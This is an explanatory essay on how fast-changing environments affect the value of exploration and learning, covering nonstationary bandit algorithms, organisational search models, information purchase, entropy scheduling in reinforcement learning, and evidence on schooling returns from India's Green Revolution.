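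0.495 × 0.505 + 0.505 × 0.99 ≈ 0.75.

By Howard's measure, a toss of the second coin provides no useful information. Even after a head, the chance of another head is 0.505, so the player should go back to the first coin. The same holds for any replacement probability of 0.02 or more, because the chance of a second head is then at most 0.99.

Thompson sampling does worse when there are more changing coins. Suppose only 1 per cent of the coins in the bag always land heads. Each changing coin then has about a 1 per cent chance of getting a draw of 1. With 500 changing coins, at least one almost certainly gets a 1, and Thompson sampling tosses one that did. With enough coins it earns at most 2 cents a step, while the first coin still offers 99 cents. Liu and colleagues prove that the gap can be arbitrarily close to a dollar.

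### Why forgetting old data does not help

The usual way to adapt a bandit algorithm to change is to make it rely less on old rewards. Some versions use only a sliding window of recent rewards, some give older rewards less weight, and some restart at intervals or when they detect a change. All of these can improve the estimate of an arm's current expected reward.

But the player in the coin game has no outdated beliefs to forget, because its beliefs about the second coin are correct and already account for the replacements. The mistake is in how the algorithm uses those beliefs, since uncertainty about a coin makes it more likely to toss that coin. Forgetting adds uncertainty, so it can make this mistake worse. According to Liu and colleagues, every variant of Thompson sampling they consider still tosses the second coin with positive probability.

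*Quick-Draw Bandits* (2025) uses simulations with very many arms to test a policy with a setting for how long payouts stay correlated over time. If that setting is too low, the policy becomes more uncertain, so it explores more, exploits less and performs worse. When payouts had no correlation from one round to the next, learning was no longer useful, and every policy did as badly as random choice. When roughly the last ten rounds were relevant, a policy designed for changing arms still clearly beat the others.

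### Predictive sampling

Liu and colleagues' alternative, predictive sampling, keeps the structure of Thompson sampling but changes what the agent draws. At each step it does the following:

1. It draws a plausible sequence of all future rewards, for every arm, from its current beliefs.
2. It works out what each arm should pay now if that sequence were the real future.
3. It pulls the arm with the highest estimate and updates its beliefs with the result.

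The method accounts for durability by estimating the present from an imagined future. If an arm never changes, an endless record of its future rewards would reveal its average exactly. The estimate in step 2 then varies as widely as a draw in Thompson sampling, and the agent explores just as much. Liu and colleagues prove that the two methods are identical in a fixed environment. If an arm changes at every step, its future rewards give no information about its present reward, so the estimate stays at the arm's overall average and never comes out high by chance.

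In the two-coin game, the estimate for the second coin always lies between 0.245 and 0.755. The estimate for the first coin is 0.99, so the agent never tosses the second coin and earns the full 99 cents.

For arms that drift, the effect is gradual. Liu and colleagues study a model in which an arm's average keeps a fraction ρ of its distance from a long-run level at each step and then receives a random shock. Given the same history, predictive sampling and Thompson sampling draw from distributions with the same mean, but the variance is smaller for predictive sampling. For an arm the agent has never pulled, with long-run variance and reward-noise variance both equal to 1, their formula gives predictive sampling 86 per cent of Thompson sampling's variance at ρ = 0.99, 56 per cent at ρ = 0.9, 13 per cent at ρ = 0.5 and 0.5 per cent at ρ = 0.1.

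Predictive sampling is still a rule of thumb. Applied to the safe and risky arms above, it tests an untried risky arm half the time when h is below 0.8 and never when h is higher. This is much better than Thompson sampling, which tests the arm half the time even at h = 1. But testing is worthwhile only when h is below about 0.65, so predictive sampling makes tests that lose reward when h is between 0.65 and 0.8. After a failure at h = 0.2, it may also retest on the second step, although waiting until the sixth would be better.

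Liu and colleagues acknowledge a case, suggested by a referee, in which predictive sampling hardly responds to how long information lasts. An arm's average is redrawn every τ steps, and its rewards have no noise. On most steps the next reward therefore equals the present one exactly, so the imagined future rewards reveal the present average whether τ is 5 or 5,000. Predictive sampling and Thompson sampling choose the arm equally often. In effect, the method depends on whether future rewards are informative about the present, which is not quite the same as how long the agent could benefit from the information.

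### The regret bound and the simulations

The general guarantee for predictive sampling limits its regret over T steps to

√(2Kσ²T · ΣΔₜ),

where K is the number of arms and σ measures how variable the rewards are. The benchmark here is someone who sees all future rewards, though not the present one, and picks the arm with the highest expected reward. Δₜ is the predictive information at step t: how much that step's rewards would add to a forecast of later ones, for an observer who had already seen every earlier reward of every arm.

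In a fixed environment, the sum of the Δₜ is limited because there is only so much to learn. Regret then grows no faster than the square root of T, and the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. In most changing environments, new information keeps arriving, so the sum and the bound on regret both grow in proportion to T. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, as Liu and colleagues show by constructing a two-armed bandit in which every policy loses at least a fixed amount per step. But when arms are redrawn with some probability, the bound falls back to zero as that probability approaches 1, because there is again nothing worth learning.

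At moderate rates of change the guarantee is weak. With one arm fixed at 0.9 and another that is redrawn as 0 or 1, the redraw probability must be above 0.78 for the bound to guarantee that predictive sampling beats random choice, and above 0.85 to guarantee that it beats Thompson sampling. The evidence for moderate rates comes from simulations.

In the first set, Liu and colleagues used two drifting arms with different combinations of ρ between 0.1 and 0.9. Predictive sampling earned more than Thompson sampling over 1,000 steps in every combination. In an example with one fast and one slow arm, it was also ahead throughout the first 200 steps, so it did not give up early reward for a later gain. Both algorithms knew the true drift parameters, so this is a fair test of whether accounting for durability helps.

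The second set of simulations compared predictive sampling with three forgetting algorithms and with a Thompson sampler that assumed the arms never changed. With two similar arms, predictive sampling collected the most reward over 2,000 steps and explored less than the others. In another bandit, one arm had an average reward of 0.65 and changed very quickly, while the other averaged 0.55 and changed slowly, so a period of high rewards from the second arm would last. The Thompson sampler eventually abandoned the slow arm. The forgetting algorithms pulled it often, whether or not its rewards were high. Predictive sampling pulled it less often, and mainly when its rewards were high. The comparison somewhat favours predictive sampling, which was again given information about how the arms drifted, while the forgetting algorithms were given only summary figures, such as the total amount of change.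 Outside a simulation, an agent would have to estimate the drift from data.

### Which changes make information go out of date?

Information is useful only through the choices it affects, so a lot of change can be harmless. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* illustrates this with a model of an online experiment that compares two versions of a product. Shocks to users' mood quickly move the rewards of both versions up and down together, while the difference between the versions drifts about five times more slowly. In one simulated run of 1,000 periods, the rewards fluctuated widely, but which version was better changed only five times. When both speeds were varied, the algorithms' performance depended only on how fast the difference drifted.

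Min and Russo give a general bound in which regret per step is at most the square root of the product of two quantities. The first is the squared regret the algorithm incurs for each bit of information it gains about the best action. The second is the entropy rate of the best action, which measures how much new uncertainty about it appears at each step. Predictable change adds nothing to this rate. If the best action changes every hour but follows the same known pattern each day, the agent doesn't need to explore to keep up with it.

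When the best action changes too fast to follow, one suggestion is to aim for an easier target. With a modified form of Thompson sampling, the agent tries to learn a sequence of good choices that switches less often, such as one that leaves an arm only when that arm falls behind the best by more than a set amount. What the agent learns about this target lasts longer, because small changes in the ranking of the arms don't make it obsolete. This remedy differs from predictive sampling in that the agent accepts a slightly worse choice so that its information stays useful.

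### Information about the next regime

Change can reduce the worth of what an agent learns about the present, but an observation can also be valuable for what it reveals about conditions after a change. *Future Information-Directed Sampling for Bayesian Nonstationary Bandits* (Song, Russo and Pacchiano, 2026) proposes an algorithm that weighs an arm's expected reward now against what pulling it would reveal about which arms will be best in future.

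When nothing carries over from one round to the next, the algorithm correctly doesn't explore. In one example with two arms, the first gives an average reward of 0.35 and the second 0.30, but a fresh draw each round decides which is better in that round. The algorithm always chooses the first arm and averages 0.35 a round, while Thompson sampling averages 0.325.

The other example has six arms and 100 rounds, with one change halfway through. Before the change, one of the first five arms pays 0.9 on average and the other four pay 0.4. After it, one of the six pays 3.0 and the rest pay 0.5. The sixth arm is never the best one before the change, but its average reward then equals the number of the arm that will be best afterwards, divided by seven. An agent that pulls the sixth arm a few times can therefore work out which arm to pull after the change.

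Each pull of the sixth arm loses 0.4 on average compared with the best arm. An agent that has to search after the change will try two or three wrong arms on average and lose 2.5 on each, about 6 in total. So up to about fifteen pulls of the sixth arm before the change are worthwhile if they identify the arm that will be best afterwards. In the simulation, Song and colleagues' algorithm lost more than the others before the change, because it used some of its pulls on the sixth arm, and lost almost nothing afterwards. Thompson sampling did not seek out the sixth arm, because that arm could not be the best at the time.

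Predictive sampling would also never choose the sixth arm, even though that arm provides the most durable information in the game. In any future it samples, one of the first five arms is worth 0.9 now, while the sixth is worth at most 6/7, or about 0.86.

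## Does faster change call for more exploration?

Management researchers have usually argued that faster change calls for more exploration. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, argued that organisations must balance refining familiar practices against generating new ones, and that new ones matter "particularly in a changing environment". The dynamic-capabilities school, built around work by Teece, Pisano and Shuen in the 1990s, emphasises a firm's ability to renew its skills as its markets change. The business writers Peters and Waterman popularised the advice that firms should have a "bias for action".

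March also wrote that change makes adaptation essential but makes it harder to learn from experience. In a faster-changing environment, an agent has more reason to explore because its old knowledge goes out of date sooner, but its new discoveries also go out of date sooner, which makes exploration less useful. Which effect is stronger depends on the rate of change, and researchers have built several formal models to find out how.

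### A seller facing two demand curves

*Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment* (Keller and Rady, 1999) studies a monopolist that does not know its demand curve (how much it would sell at each price). The curve switches at random between two possibilities. The monopolist knows how likely a switch is but can't see when one happens, so it must infer the current curve from its sales.

Keller and Rady find that the firm's best policy falls into one of two regimes, depending on the discount rate and how often the demand curve switches. In one regime the firm experiments to an extreme degree and tracks the current curve well, while in the other it experiments moderately and tracks the curve poorly. The best policy jumps between the two, with no intermediate amounts of experimentation.

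An example with invented numbers shows how such a jump can happen. Suppose weekly sales at price p are 15 − 1.5p under one curve and 9 − 0.5p under the other, plus random noise. The best price is 5 under the first curve, earning 37.5 a week, and 9 under the second, earning 40.5. A seller who thinks the two curves equally likely expects to earn p(12 − p), so the best price for this week alone is 6, which earns 36. But average sales at that price are 6 under both curves, so the seller learns nothing from the week's sales about which curve applies.

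The seller learns only by moving the price away from 6. The gap between the two curves at price p is |p − 6|, and over a short period the information in noisy sales is proportional to the square of that gap. The expected loss of revenue is also (p − 6)², so each unit of lost revenue yields the same amount of information whether the price moves a little or a lot. The seller should therefore move the price as far as it can if the information is worth more than the lost revenue, and stay at 6 if it is worth less. The information is worth less when the present curve will not last long, so slightly faster switching can change the best policy from large experiments to none.

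In the regime with moderate experimentation, Keller and Rady's monopolist eventually becomes "trapped" and uses only some of the actions open to it. The seller in the example could become trapped at a price of about 6, because sales at that price fit both curves. Since the curve may have switched in the meantime, the seller's beliefs drift back towards even odds if the two curves are equally common, and at even odds the best price for the week is again 6.

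### Ten arms and random shocks

Posen and Levinthal (2012), in *Chasing a Moving Target*, test the common view with a bandit model. A firm repeatedly chooses among ten policies, the arms of the bandit, and each choice earns 1 or loses 1. The arms' success probabilities are drawn from a distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.22. In each period, a shock occurs with probability η. Each arm then has a 50% chance of having its success probability redrawn, so the change rate h for a single arm is η/2.

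The firm's belief about an arm is the average of all the results it has ever had from that arm. It chooses by a rule called softmax, in which the probability of picking arm i is proportional to

exp(10qᵢ/τ),

where qᵢ is its belief about the arm's chance of success. The number τ is the search intensity, and a higher τ makes differences in belief matter less. Suppose a firm believes that one arm succeeds 80 per cent of the time and two others 70 per cent. It picks the first arm 96 per cent of the time if τ is 0.25, 79 per cent if τ is 0.5 and 58 per cent if τ is 1.

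Posen and Levinthal simulated 25,000 firms for 500 periods. Without shocks, the best search intensity was 0.56. It rose as shocks became more frequent, peaked at a shock probability of about 1 per cent, and then fell. They tested probabilities from 0 to 32 per cent, so over most of that range, more frequent shocks lowered the best search intensity. March had simulated only one rate of turbulence, 2 per cent, and found that more exploration helped. This agrees with Posen and Levinthal's results, in which the best search intensity at 2 per cent is still higher than without shocks.

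To find out why the curve turns, they froze some firms' beliefs at period 400 and compared the accuracy of those beliefs at period 500 with that of firms that had kept learning. As the probability of a shock rose from 0 to 1 per cent, frozen beliefs lost accuracy much faster, so a firm gave up less by trying something other than its favourite arm. Continued learning also improved accuracy more, and both effects favoured search. Above 1 per cent, the loss of accuracy from freezing levelled off, partly because the firms knew less to begin with, and the gains from learning grew more slowly. Above 2 per cent, those gains levelled off and then shrank, because what firms learned soon went out of date. At the highest rates, firms could learn so little that the choice of τ hardly affected their performance.

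Posen and Levinthal illustrate the argument with the car industry after 2007, when oil prices rose sharply. General Motors moved resources into an electric car, the Volt. By the time it went on sale in 2010, oil had become cheaper again and buyers had less money. Ford had put more of its effort into refining existing engines and models. The case shows how continuing change can reduce the payoff to exploration, but it is weak evidence that Ford chose better, because Posen and Levinthal note that later rises in fuel prices might make General Motors' investment worthwhile.

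### What if firms discard old evidence?

LiCalzi and Marchiori (2014), in *Pack Light on the Move*, reran this model and objected to two of its assumptions. They thought 500 periods was too short to show how firms behave in the long run. They also thought it implausible that a firm in a changing world would average all its past results, including those from before a shock.

The more experience such a firm has with an arm, the longer it takes to notice that the arm has become worse. Suppose it has tried an arm 100 times and succeeded 80 times, and a shock then lowers the arm's chance of success to 20 per cent. On average, it takes another 100 tries for the firm's estimate of that chance to fall to 50 per cent.

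LiCalzi and Marchiori therefore tried two rules for discarding evidence. Under the first, M1, a firm that has tried an arm at least 30 times splits its record for that arm into an older and a newer half. The more the average rewards of the two halves differ, the more likely the firm is to delete the older half. If the average reward has fallen from 0.6 to −0.2, for example, the probability of deletion is 40 per cent. Under the second rule, M2, a firm that deletes old results in this way also resets its belief to 50 per cent for every arm it has not tried since the previous deletion. Both rules help a firm abandon an arm that has become bad, and M2 also helps it return to arms that may have become good.

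Both rules earned more than Posen and Levinthal's rule whenever there were shocks. With τ at 0.5 and 5,000 periods, a firm that averaged all its results earned about 0.6 a period in a stable world, but only about 0.2 with a shock probability of 0.5 per cent. At 32 per cent it earned almost nothing, the same as choosing at random, while firms that discarded old evidence still did slightly better.

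Over 5,000 periods, the best search intensity (τ) fell steadily under all three rules, including the original one, as the probability of a shock rose from 0.5 to 32 per cent. Over 500 periods, it fell under M2 but stayed roughly flat under M1. For the original rule, LiCalzi and Marchiori found a dip at 1 per cent, which they suspect is noise. They had searched for the best τ in steps of 0.01, whereas Posen and Levinthal had fitted a curve through results for five values.

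Part of the disagreement comes from what τ does in each model. In Posen and Levinthal's, a high τ leads a firm to try more arms, which also compensates for slow forgetting because the firm can correct outdated beliefs about its other arms sooner. Some of the extra search that helps at low rates of turbulence may therefore make up for poor use of evidence, and a firm that discards stale results needs less of that search. Posen and Levinthal report similar results for firms that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, but Bayesian updating discounts old evidence only if the firm's model allows for shocks.

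LiCalzi and Marchiori call the inverted U a visual artefact, because it appears in their long simulations only if the graph includes the point for zero turbulence. But some environments really are stable, and the best search intensity there is lower than in a world with rare shocks. Likewise, with the safe and risky arms, retests became worthwhile only once the risky arm could change. Both sets of simulations therefore support more search in a world with rare shocks than in one with none. In Posen and Levinthal's simulations, further turbulence starts to reverse this effect at a shock probability of about 1 per cent, but in the long simulations the reversal has already begun by 0.5 per cent, the lowest positive rate tested.

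### Search intensity is different from switching

A firm's search intensity, τ, is a setting in its decision rule, but how often the firm switches arms from one choice to the next also depends on its beliefs. Suppose τ is 0.5 and a firm believes that its favourite arm succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the other nine succeed 50 per cent of the time. It then picks the favourite 98 per cent of the time. If a shock and some disappointing results lower its belief about the favourite to 65 per cent, it picks that arm only 69 per cent of the time, although τ has not changed.

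Posen and Levinthal found this effect throughout their simulations. With τ fixed at 0.5, the variance of a firm's beliefs across arms fell by nearly a third as the shock probability rose from 0 to 8 per cent, and firms switched more. They call this an action bias. LiCalzi and Marchiori found that switching over 500 periods rose with turbulence under all three rules they tested. The same τ can produce different amounts of switching under different rules. In a stable world with τ at 0.5, firms that averaged everything were switching 26 per cent of the time after 5,000 periods, compared with 13 per cent under M1 and 15 per cent under M2.

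Firms in turbulent industries may therefore change course more often even if the best search intensity for them is lower. Counting their changes would not show whether they were exploring more by design, or whether exploring more improved their performance. Many of the switches are also poor exploration, because softmax does not directly account for how much a firm would learn from an arm or how long the information would last. Posen and Levinthal show that a high τ leads firms to try unfamiliar arms more often, but this is because firms tend to expect less from those arms.

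### The size and direction of change

When the environment changes more often, a discovery stays useful for less time, but larger changes can make the discovery more valuable while it lasts. At a change rate of 0.1, the delivery robot's map was worth less than the 30 units lost in making it. If the layouts differed so much that a good map saved four units per step instead of one, the map would be worth about 37 units, which is more than the robot would lose by making it.

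Stieglitz, Knudsen and Becker (2015), in *Adaptation and inertia in dynamic environments*, separate the frequency, size and direction of change. They find that frequent changes of direction favour organisations that explore little. The best strategy is then to find actions that perform well on average across conditions and keep to them. Greater variance in the environment, persistent trends, and large, rare shocks all favour exploration. A trend keeps a discovery useful because conditions go on moving the same way. After a large, rare shock, the organisation has plenty of time to use what it finds before the next one.

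Stieglitz and colleagues also find that the best-performing organisations in dynamic environments are generally more inert than less successful ones. This comparison alone does not show that inertia caused their success, because an organisation that happens to have a good strategy also has less reason to change it. Their separate results on frequent changes of direction are better evidence that inertia can improve performance.

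Changes can also improve or worsen the options as a whole. Posen and Levinthal tested this with the shock probability fixed at 5 per cent. When shocks made the arms better on average, the best search intensity, τ, went up. A firm that mostly used one arm saw its results improve and credited that arm, without noticing that the others had improved too. It then switched less, so it needed a higher τ to compensate. When shocks made the arms worse on average, firms became dissatisfied with their favourite arms and switched more, so the best τ was lower. A firm in a declining market may therefore feel the most pressure to try something new, even though it would benefit least from deliberately searching more.

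### How often should an agent buy information?

In a bandit, an agent learns about an arm only by using it, which makes exploration hard to separate from other reasons for switching arms. *When and what to learn in a changing world* (Barilla, 2024) avoids this problem with a model in which the agent buys information separately from acting. An investor, for example, can research a market without investing in it. The world is in one of two states and switches between them at random. The agent acts continuously and decides when to buy information and how much. Each purchase has a fixed price plus a charge that depends on how much the agent learns.

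Between purchases, the agent becomes less certain. If the long-run share of time in the first state is π, and the agent starts out believing that the world is in that state with probability p, its belief after a time t is

π + (p − π)e^(−ht),

where h is the change rate in continuous time. With π = 0.5 and h = 0.1, a belief of 90 per cent falls to 74 per cent after five periods. With h = 1, it falls as far in half a period, so an agent that wanted to stay as well informed would have to buy information ten times as often.

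Barilla finds that the agent eventually either stops buying information or buys it in a regular cycle. The 2025 version of the paper proves how the length of the cycle depends on the change rate, h, when the problem treats the two states symmetrically. Purchases are extremely rare when the state hardly ever changes, and they become more frequent as h rises from near zero. Above some threshold the agent never buys, because information goes out of date too fast to be worth its price. Just below that threshold, faster change makes purchases rarer. In between, for some payoffs and prices, the frequency rises and falls more than once as h increases.

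The model can also have what Barilla calls a learning trap. An agent that starts out well informed keeps buying information forever, but one that starts out too uncertain never buys any, even though prices and the rate of change are the same for both. In such cases, the rate of change alone does not determine whether an agent should explore.

Davies (2024), in *Learning about a changing state*, reaches a different result with another model of a changing state. Here the state is a number that drifts at random, like a share price. Signals are available at fixed times, and the agent chooses how precise each one should be. It then estimates the state, with a loss equal to the square of its error. Once an agent that looks only at its present loss has started buying information, the precision it buys each time is

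1/√c − 1/(√c + v),

where c is the price of a unit of precision and v is the variance the state has gained since the last signal. With c = 0.25, the best precision is 0.33 when v is 0.1, 1.33 when v is 1 and 1.90 when v is 10. It rises towards 2 and never falls, so in this model faster change always calls for more information.

The results differ mainly because the agents use what they learn at different times. Davies's agent makes its estimate as soon as a signal arrives, before the information goes out of date. Faster change only makes the agent more uncertain beforehand, which makes the next signal more valuable. Barilla's agent has to act on its information until the next purchase, and the state may switch in the meantime. The common view therefore fits cases where an agent can check the current state just before each decision, such as looking at the weather before going out. It fits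 less well when information is worth its price only if the agent can use it for a long time.

### Exploring after a change and in calm periods

Faster change can raise the average amount an agent should explore without changing the rule for when it should explore. Suppose an agent needs ten one-step tests to find the best option after each change, and doesn't explore at other times. If changes come every 200 steps, tests take up 5 per cent of its time. If they come every 20 steps, tests take up half of it. If they came every ten steps, the agent would spend all its time testing and never use what it found, so it would do better to give up the rule and choose an option that is good on average.

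A timing rule like this requires the agent to notice changes. In *Chasing Demand*, Keskin and Zeevi study a seller whose demand curve changes unpredictably. They show that the seller can earn substantially more when demand changes in bursts than when it changes smoothly, even though a burst can make all past sales data useless at once. The seller can easily detect a burst and then learn the new curve, but may charge the wrong price for a long time before noticing a gradual change. Keskin and Zeevi propose repeatedly testing for a change if demand moves in bursts, and continually experimenting with prices and giving older sales less weight if it moves smoothly. A seller in a changing market should collect more information in total than a seller in a stable one, but will have less that is still relevant.

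*Tracking Drift* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes Adaptive Entropy Scheduling, a deep reinforcement learning method that raises exploration after the environment changes and lowers it in calm periods. Many algorithms give the agent a bonus for entropy, the randomness of its choice of actions, so that it keeps trying different ones. The weight that sets the size of this bonus, λ, is often fixed, or adjusted towards a target that doesn't depend on whether the environment has changed. An agent may then act too randomly while the environment is stable and not randomly enough after it changes.

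Wang and colleagues derive a limit on the agent's regret to which each step contributes

C₁ξ/λ + C₂λ,

where ξ is how far the best policy has just moved and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first term is the loss from adapting too slowly, and the second is the loss from needless randomness. The sum is smallest at λ = √(C₁ξ/C₂), so if the best policy moves four times as far, the weight should double. The agent cannot observe ξ, so the method uses the errors in its predictions of future reward, which tend to grow when the environment changes. It takes the value that 90 per cent of recent errors fall below, smooths it over time and sets λ accordingly.

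This formula is better support for updating faster after a change than for exploring more. Its weight always rises with ξ, which seems to contradict the models in which the best amount of search falls under rapid change. But the derivation uses a simplified problem in which the learner receives feedback about all its options at every step, so it does not need to explore to get information. The first term originally depends on how fast the learner updates its policy, and Wang and colleagues then tie that speed to λ, so that both rise together. Their proof also assumes that the speed of updating never decreases, so it does not strictly cover lowering λ in calm periods. Complexity Science Hub's *Learning at the square root of environmental change* describes a similar rule for living organisms, which also applies to the rate of learning.

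The case for the schedule therefore depends mainly on experiments. Wang and colleagues added it to four existing algorithms and trained them on 12 tasks, most of them involving simulated robots, with sudden, gradual, periodic and mixed changes. After sudden changes, agents with the schedule returned to their earlier performance sooner in every task. For Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used algorithm, average recovery time fell from 14.0 to 7.7 per cent of the training period. For the other three algorithms, it fell by about 30 to 45 per cent.

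Agents that recovered faster did not always lose a much smaller share of their reward to change. On one set of simulated robots with sudden changes, the schedule raised Soft Actor-Critic's overall score from 0.67 to 0.87, on a scale where 1 is its usual score in an unchanging environment. But the schedule also raised its score in the unchanging environment to 1.24, so the share lost to change fell only from 33 to 30 per cent. For another algorithm, MEow, the share fell from 27 to 3 per cent on the same robots. Since Soft Actor-Critic improved even in the unchanging environment, some of its benefit came from a better overall level of exploration. To measure the effect of timing alone, an experimenter would need to compare the schedule with a constant weight that produced the same average randomness.

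## Does change make it pay to improve one's own abilities?

When an agent improves its own abilities, the effect of change on the payoff depends on the kind of skill. A specific skill fits only the present conditions. For example, the delivery robot might practise one tight corner until it can take it at full speed, but the practice is wasted if the workmen remove the corner. A general skill stays useful after a change. Some general skills, such as steering smoothly, are just as useful in a building that never changes, while getting quicker at learning new layouts helps only if the robot has to learn another one.

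### An example of faster relearning

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent earns one unit per step when it is competent and nothing when it is not. Each change makes it incompetent, and it needs 20 steps without another change to recover. An investment cuts this to 5 steps. The agent is competent at a given moment if the environment has not changed during its last 20 steps, or its last 5 after the investment. The share of time it gains is therefore

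(1 − h)^5 − (1 − h)^20.

The table compares investing in the ability to relearn with investing in a specific skill that adds one unit per step until the next change. The specific skill's total value equals its effective horizon. The ability to relearn survives every change, so its total value is the share of time gained multiplied by the full horizon, which is 100 steps at a discount factor γ of 0.99.

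| Change rate h | Specific skill, total value | Faster relearning, share of time gained | Faster relearning, total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.13 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.47 | 47 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.17 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.03 | 3 |

The specific skill loses value as h increases. Faster relearning is worth nothing to an agent that is already competent in a fixed environment, although it would save a new agent 15 steps once. When changes are rare, faster relearning saves about 15 steps after each one, so the gain is roughly 15h. The gain peaks at h ≈ 0.09 and then falls, because the next change increasingly comes before even the fast learner has recovered. At h = 0.5, the five steps the fast learner needs pass without a change only 3 per cent of the time.

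If the agent gives up 30 units of reward for each investment, investing in the specific skill is worthwhile when h is below about 0.024, and investing in faster relearning is worthwhile when h is between about 0.03 and 0.21. When h is above about 0.21, neither investment is worthwhile.

The position of the peak depends on how fast the improved agent relearns. If it relearned in a single step, the gain would peak at 0.81, when h ≈ 0.15. If it relearned instantly, the gain would be 1 − (1 − h)^20, which never falls as h rises. So the payoff declines under rapid change only because the improved agent still takes time to relearn. The example also assumes that the agent always relearns at the same speed, although neural networks can lose their ability to learn after many changes.

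### Training that is useful to only one employer

Economists have made a similar distinction about workers since at least the 1960s. Becker (1994), in *Investment in Human Capital*, divides on-the-job training into general training, which is useful in many firms, and specific training, which raises a worker's productivity more in the firm that provides it than in other firms. Most training mixes the two. A machinist who trains in the army can later work for a steel or aircraft company, but a fighter pilot's combat training has little use outside the military. Knowing how one company is organised also has little use in another.

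In Becker's analysis, the change that matters is a worker's move to another employer. A firm that pays for specific training loses its investment if the worker leaves, and a worker who pays for it loses theirs if the firm dismisses them. How much either will pay therefore depends on how likely they are to part, just as the value of the specific skill in the table depends on h. But the firm can give trained workers a reason to stay by paying them more than they could earn elsewhere. Becker concludes that firms and workers will share both the cost of specific training and the return, and that turnover should be lowest among workers whose training is most specific.

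Becker's general training is still different from learning faster. A machinist's skill earns a return even if nobody changes jobs and the machines stay the same for decades. The skill remains useful if the machinist changes employers but might not if the machines change, so whether a skill counts as general depends on what is changing.

### Education as a way to keep up

*Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) models education as helping managers adopt new techniques sooner, a benefit that exists only if technology changes. Growth theorists of the time instead treated education as making workers better at fixed jobs, a benefit that could continue even if technology stood still.

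In the simpler model, firms use the best techniques known some years earlier, and education shortens the lag. Cutting the lag from ten years to five raises the level of technology in use by about 10 per cent if technology improves by 2 per cent a year, and by about 22 per cent if it improves by 4 per cent a year.

In the other model, firms continually close part of the gap between the technology they use and the best available. If they close it at a rate φ and the best technology improves at a rate g, the technology in use eventually settles at a share

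φ / (φ + g)

of the best available. Education raises φ. Nelson and Phelps show that the proportional gain from a higher φ always increases with g, which seems to contradict the rise and fall in the relearning example.

The contradiction comes from measuring the gain in two ways, as a proportion and in percentage points. Suppose education doubles φ from 0.1 to 0.2. The technology in use then rises from 83 to 91 per cent of the best available when g is 0.02, from 42 to 59 per cent when g is 0.14, and from 17 to 29 per cent when g is 0.5. As g increases, the proportional gain grows from 9 to 41 to 71 per cent, but the gain in percentage points rises from 8 to 17 and then falls to 12. The relearning example follows the same pattern. The fast learner is competent for about 5 times as long as the slow one at h = 0.1 and about 210 times as long at h = 0.3, where neither is competent often.

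The proportional gain is a sensible measure for an economy whose output grows with the best technology. An agent with a ceiling on its reward per step should instead compare the absolute gain with the reward it gives up to get it. The choice of measure hardly matters for ordinary rates of economic growth, because both measures are still rising at a few per cent a year.

As evidence, Nelson and Phelps note that more educated American farmers tended to adopt useful innovations earlier. They concede that part of this correlation may be spurious, because prosperous and progressive farming families could better afford to educate their children.

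The economist T. W. Schultz called this kind of ability "the ability to deal with disequilibria," and the monograph *Value of the ability to deal with disequilibria* (1974) bases a theory of the economic value of schooling on it. A disequilibrium is a period in which people have not yet adjusted to new conditions, so some resources would earn more in another use. *The Economics of Education in a World Of Change* (Bowman, 1993) explains that Schultz saw such periods as signs of new opportunities. The ability to find and use these opportunities is also called "allocative" ability, as opposed to "worker" ability, and studies in the United States and India have linked it to more schooling.

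Bowman sees a paradox in this. Specialisation produces much of the progress that upsets old arrangements, but a general education seems the best preparation for such upsets. Bowman also takes a good reason to specialise from the economist Sherwin Rosen: learning a skill takes the same investment however much one later uses it, so the return is highest for a skill in constant use. Frequent change weakens this argument because it shortens the time a skill is in use. Bowman answers that greater specialisation makes sense in advanced economies if people already have a good general education and are ready for their field to change. General ability then makes specialising easier, as in the relearning example, where the agent learns a new specific skill in 5 steps instead of 20.

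### Schooling and new seeds in India

The Green Revolution gave economists a way to test whether change raises the return to schooling. High-yielding varieties of wheat, rice and maize reached India in the mid-1960s, and new varieties kept coming. They were more sensitive to water and fertiliser than traditional seeds, so farmers repeatedly had to decide which to plant and how to grow them. The new seeds suited some regions but were of little use in others because of differences in soil and climate.

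Foster and Rosenzweig (1996), in *Technical Change and Human-Capital Returns and Investments*, used these regional differences to study how technical change affected the return to schooling. Their data came from a national survey that covered 4,118 rural households in 250 villages from 1968 to 1971, with another round in 1982 (Rosenzweig 2021, *BREAD IGC Lectures on Education*). They compared the same farmers' profits at the two dates and measured a district's technical change as the growth in profits that changes in assets, prices and weather could not explain. They then estimated whether primary schooling had become more profitable where this measure was higher.

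Primary schooling became more valuable to farmers where new seeds brought rapid technical change. *Microeconomic Approaches to Development* (Rosenzweig, 2010) reports that before the seeds arrived, farmers with primary schooling earned about 10 per cent more than unschooled farmers with similar assets. By the end of the period, the difference had grown to 40 per cent in states with rapid technical change, but it was unchanged where the seeds were of little use. Schooling beyond primary level made no important difference. In the estimates from Rosenzweig's lectures, every 100 rupees of technical change added about 56 rupees to the advantage of a farmer with primary schooling. The margin of error runs from roughly 13 to 98 rupees, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size.

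Following the same farmers over time removes the effect of any difference between them that affected profits equally at both dates, but not the effect of a difference that began to matter only when the new seeds arrived. For example, if farmers with schooling also had more natural ability, and ability was most useful for growing unfamiliar crops, part of the 40 per cent would be due to ability.

### Did schooled farmers know more or learn faster?

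The schooled farmers might have started with better information about the seeds, or they might have learned more from growing them. Rosenzweig separates these explanations with a model in which each farmer must find the right amount of an input, such as fertiliser. Profit falls with the square of the farmer's error, so what matters is how uncertain the farmer is about the right amount. After N seasons of use, this uncertainty (the variance of the farmer's estimate) is

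1 / (ρ₀ + ρN),

where ρ₀ is the precision of what the farmer knew at the start and ρ is the precision added by each season.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ρ₀ and ρ are both 1 for an unschooled farmer. If schooling doubles ρ₀, the schooled farmer's uncertainty is lower by 0.5 at the start, 0.17 after one season and 0.02 after five. If schooling doubles ρ instead, the two farmers start with the same uncertainty, and the schooled farmer's is lower by 0.17 after one season and 0.08 after five. So an advantage in information is largest at the start, while an advantage in learning appears only after some experience.

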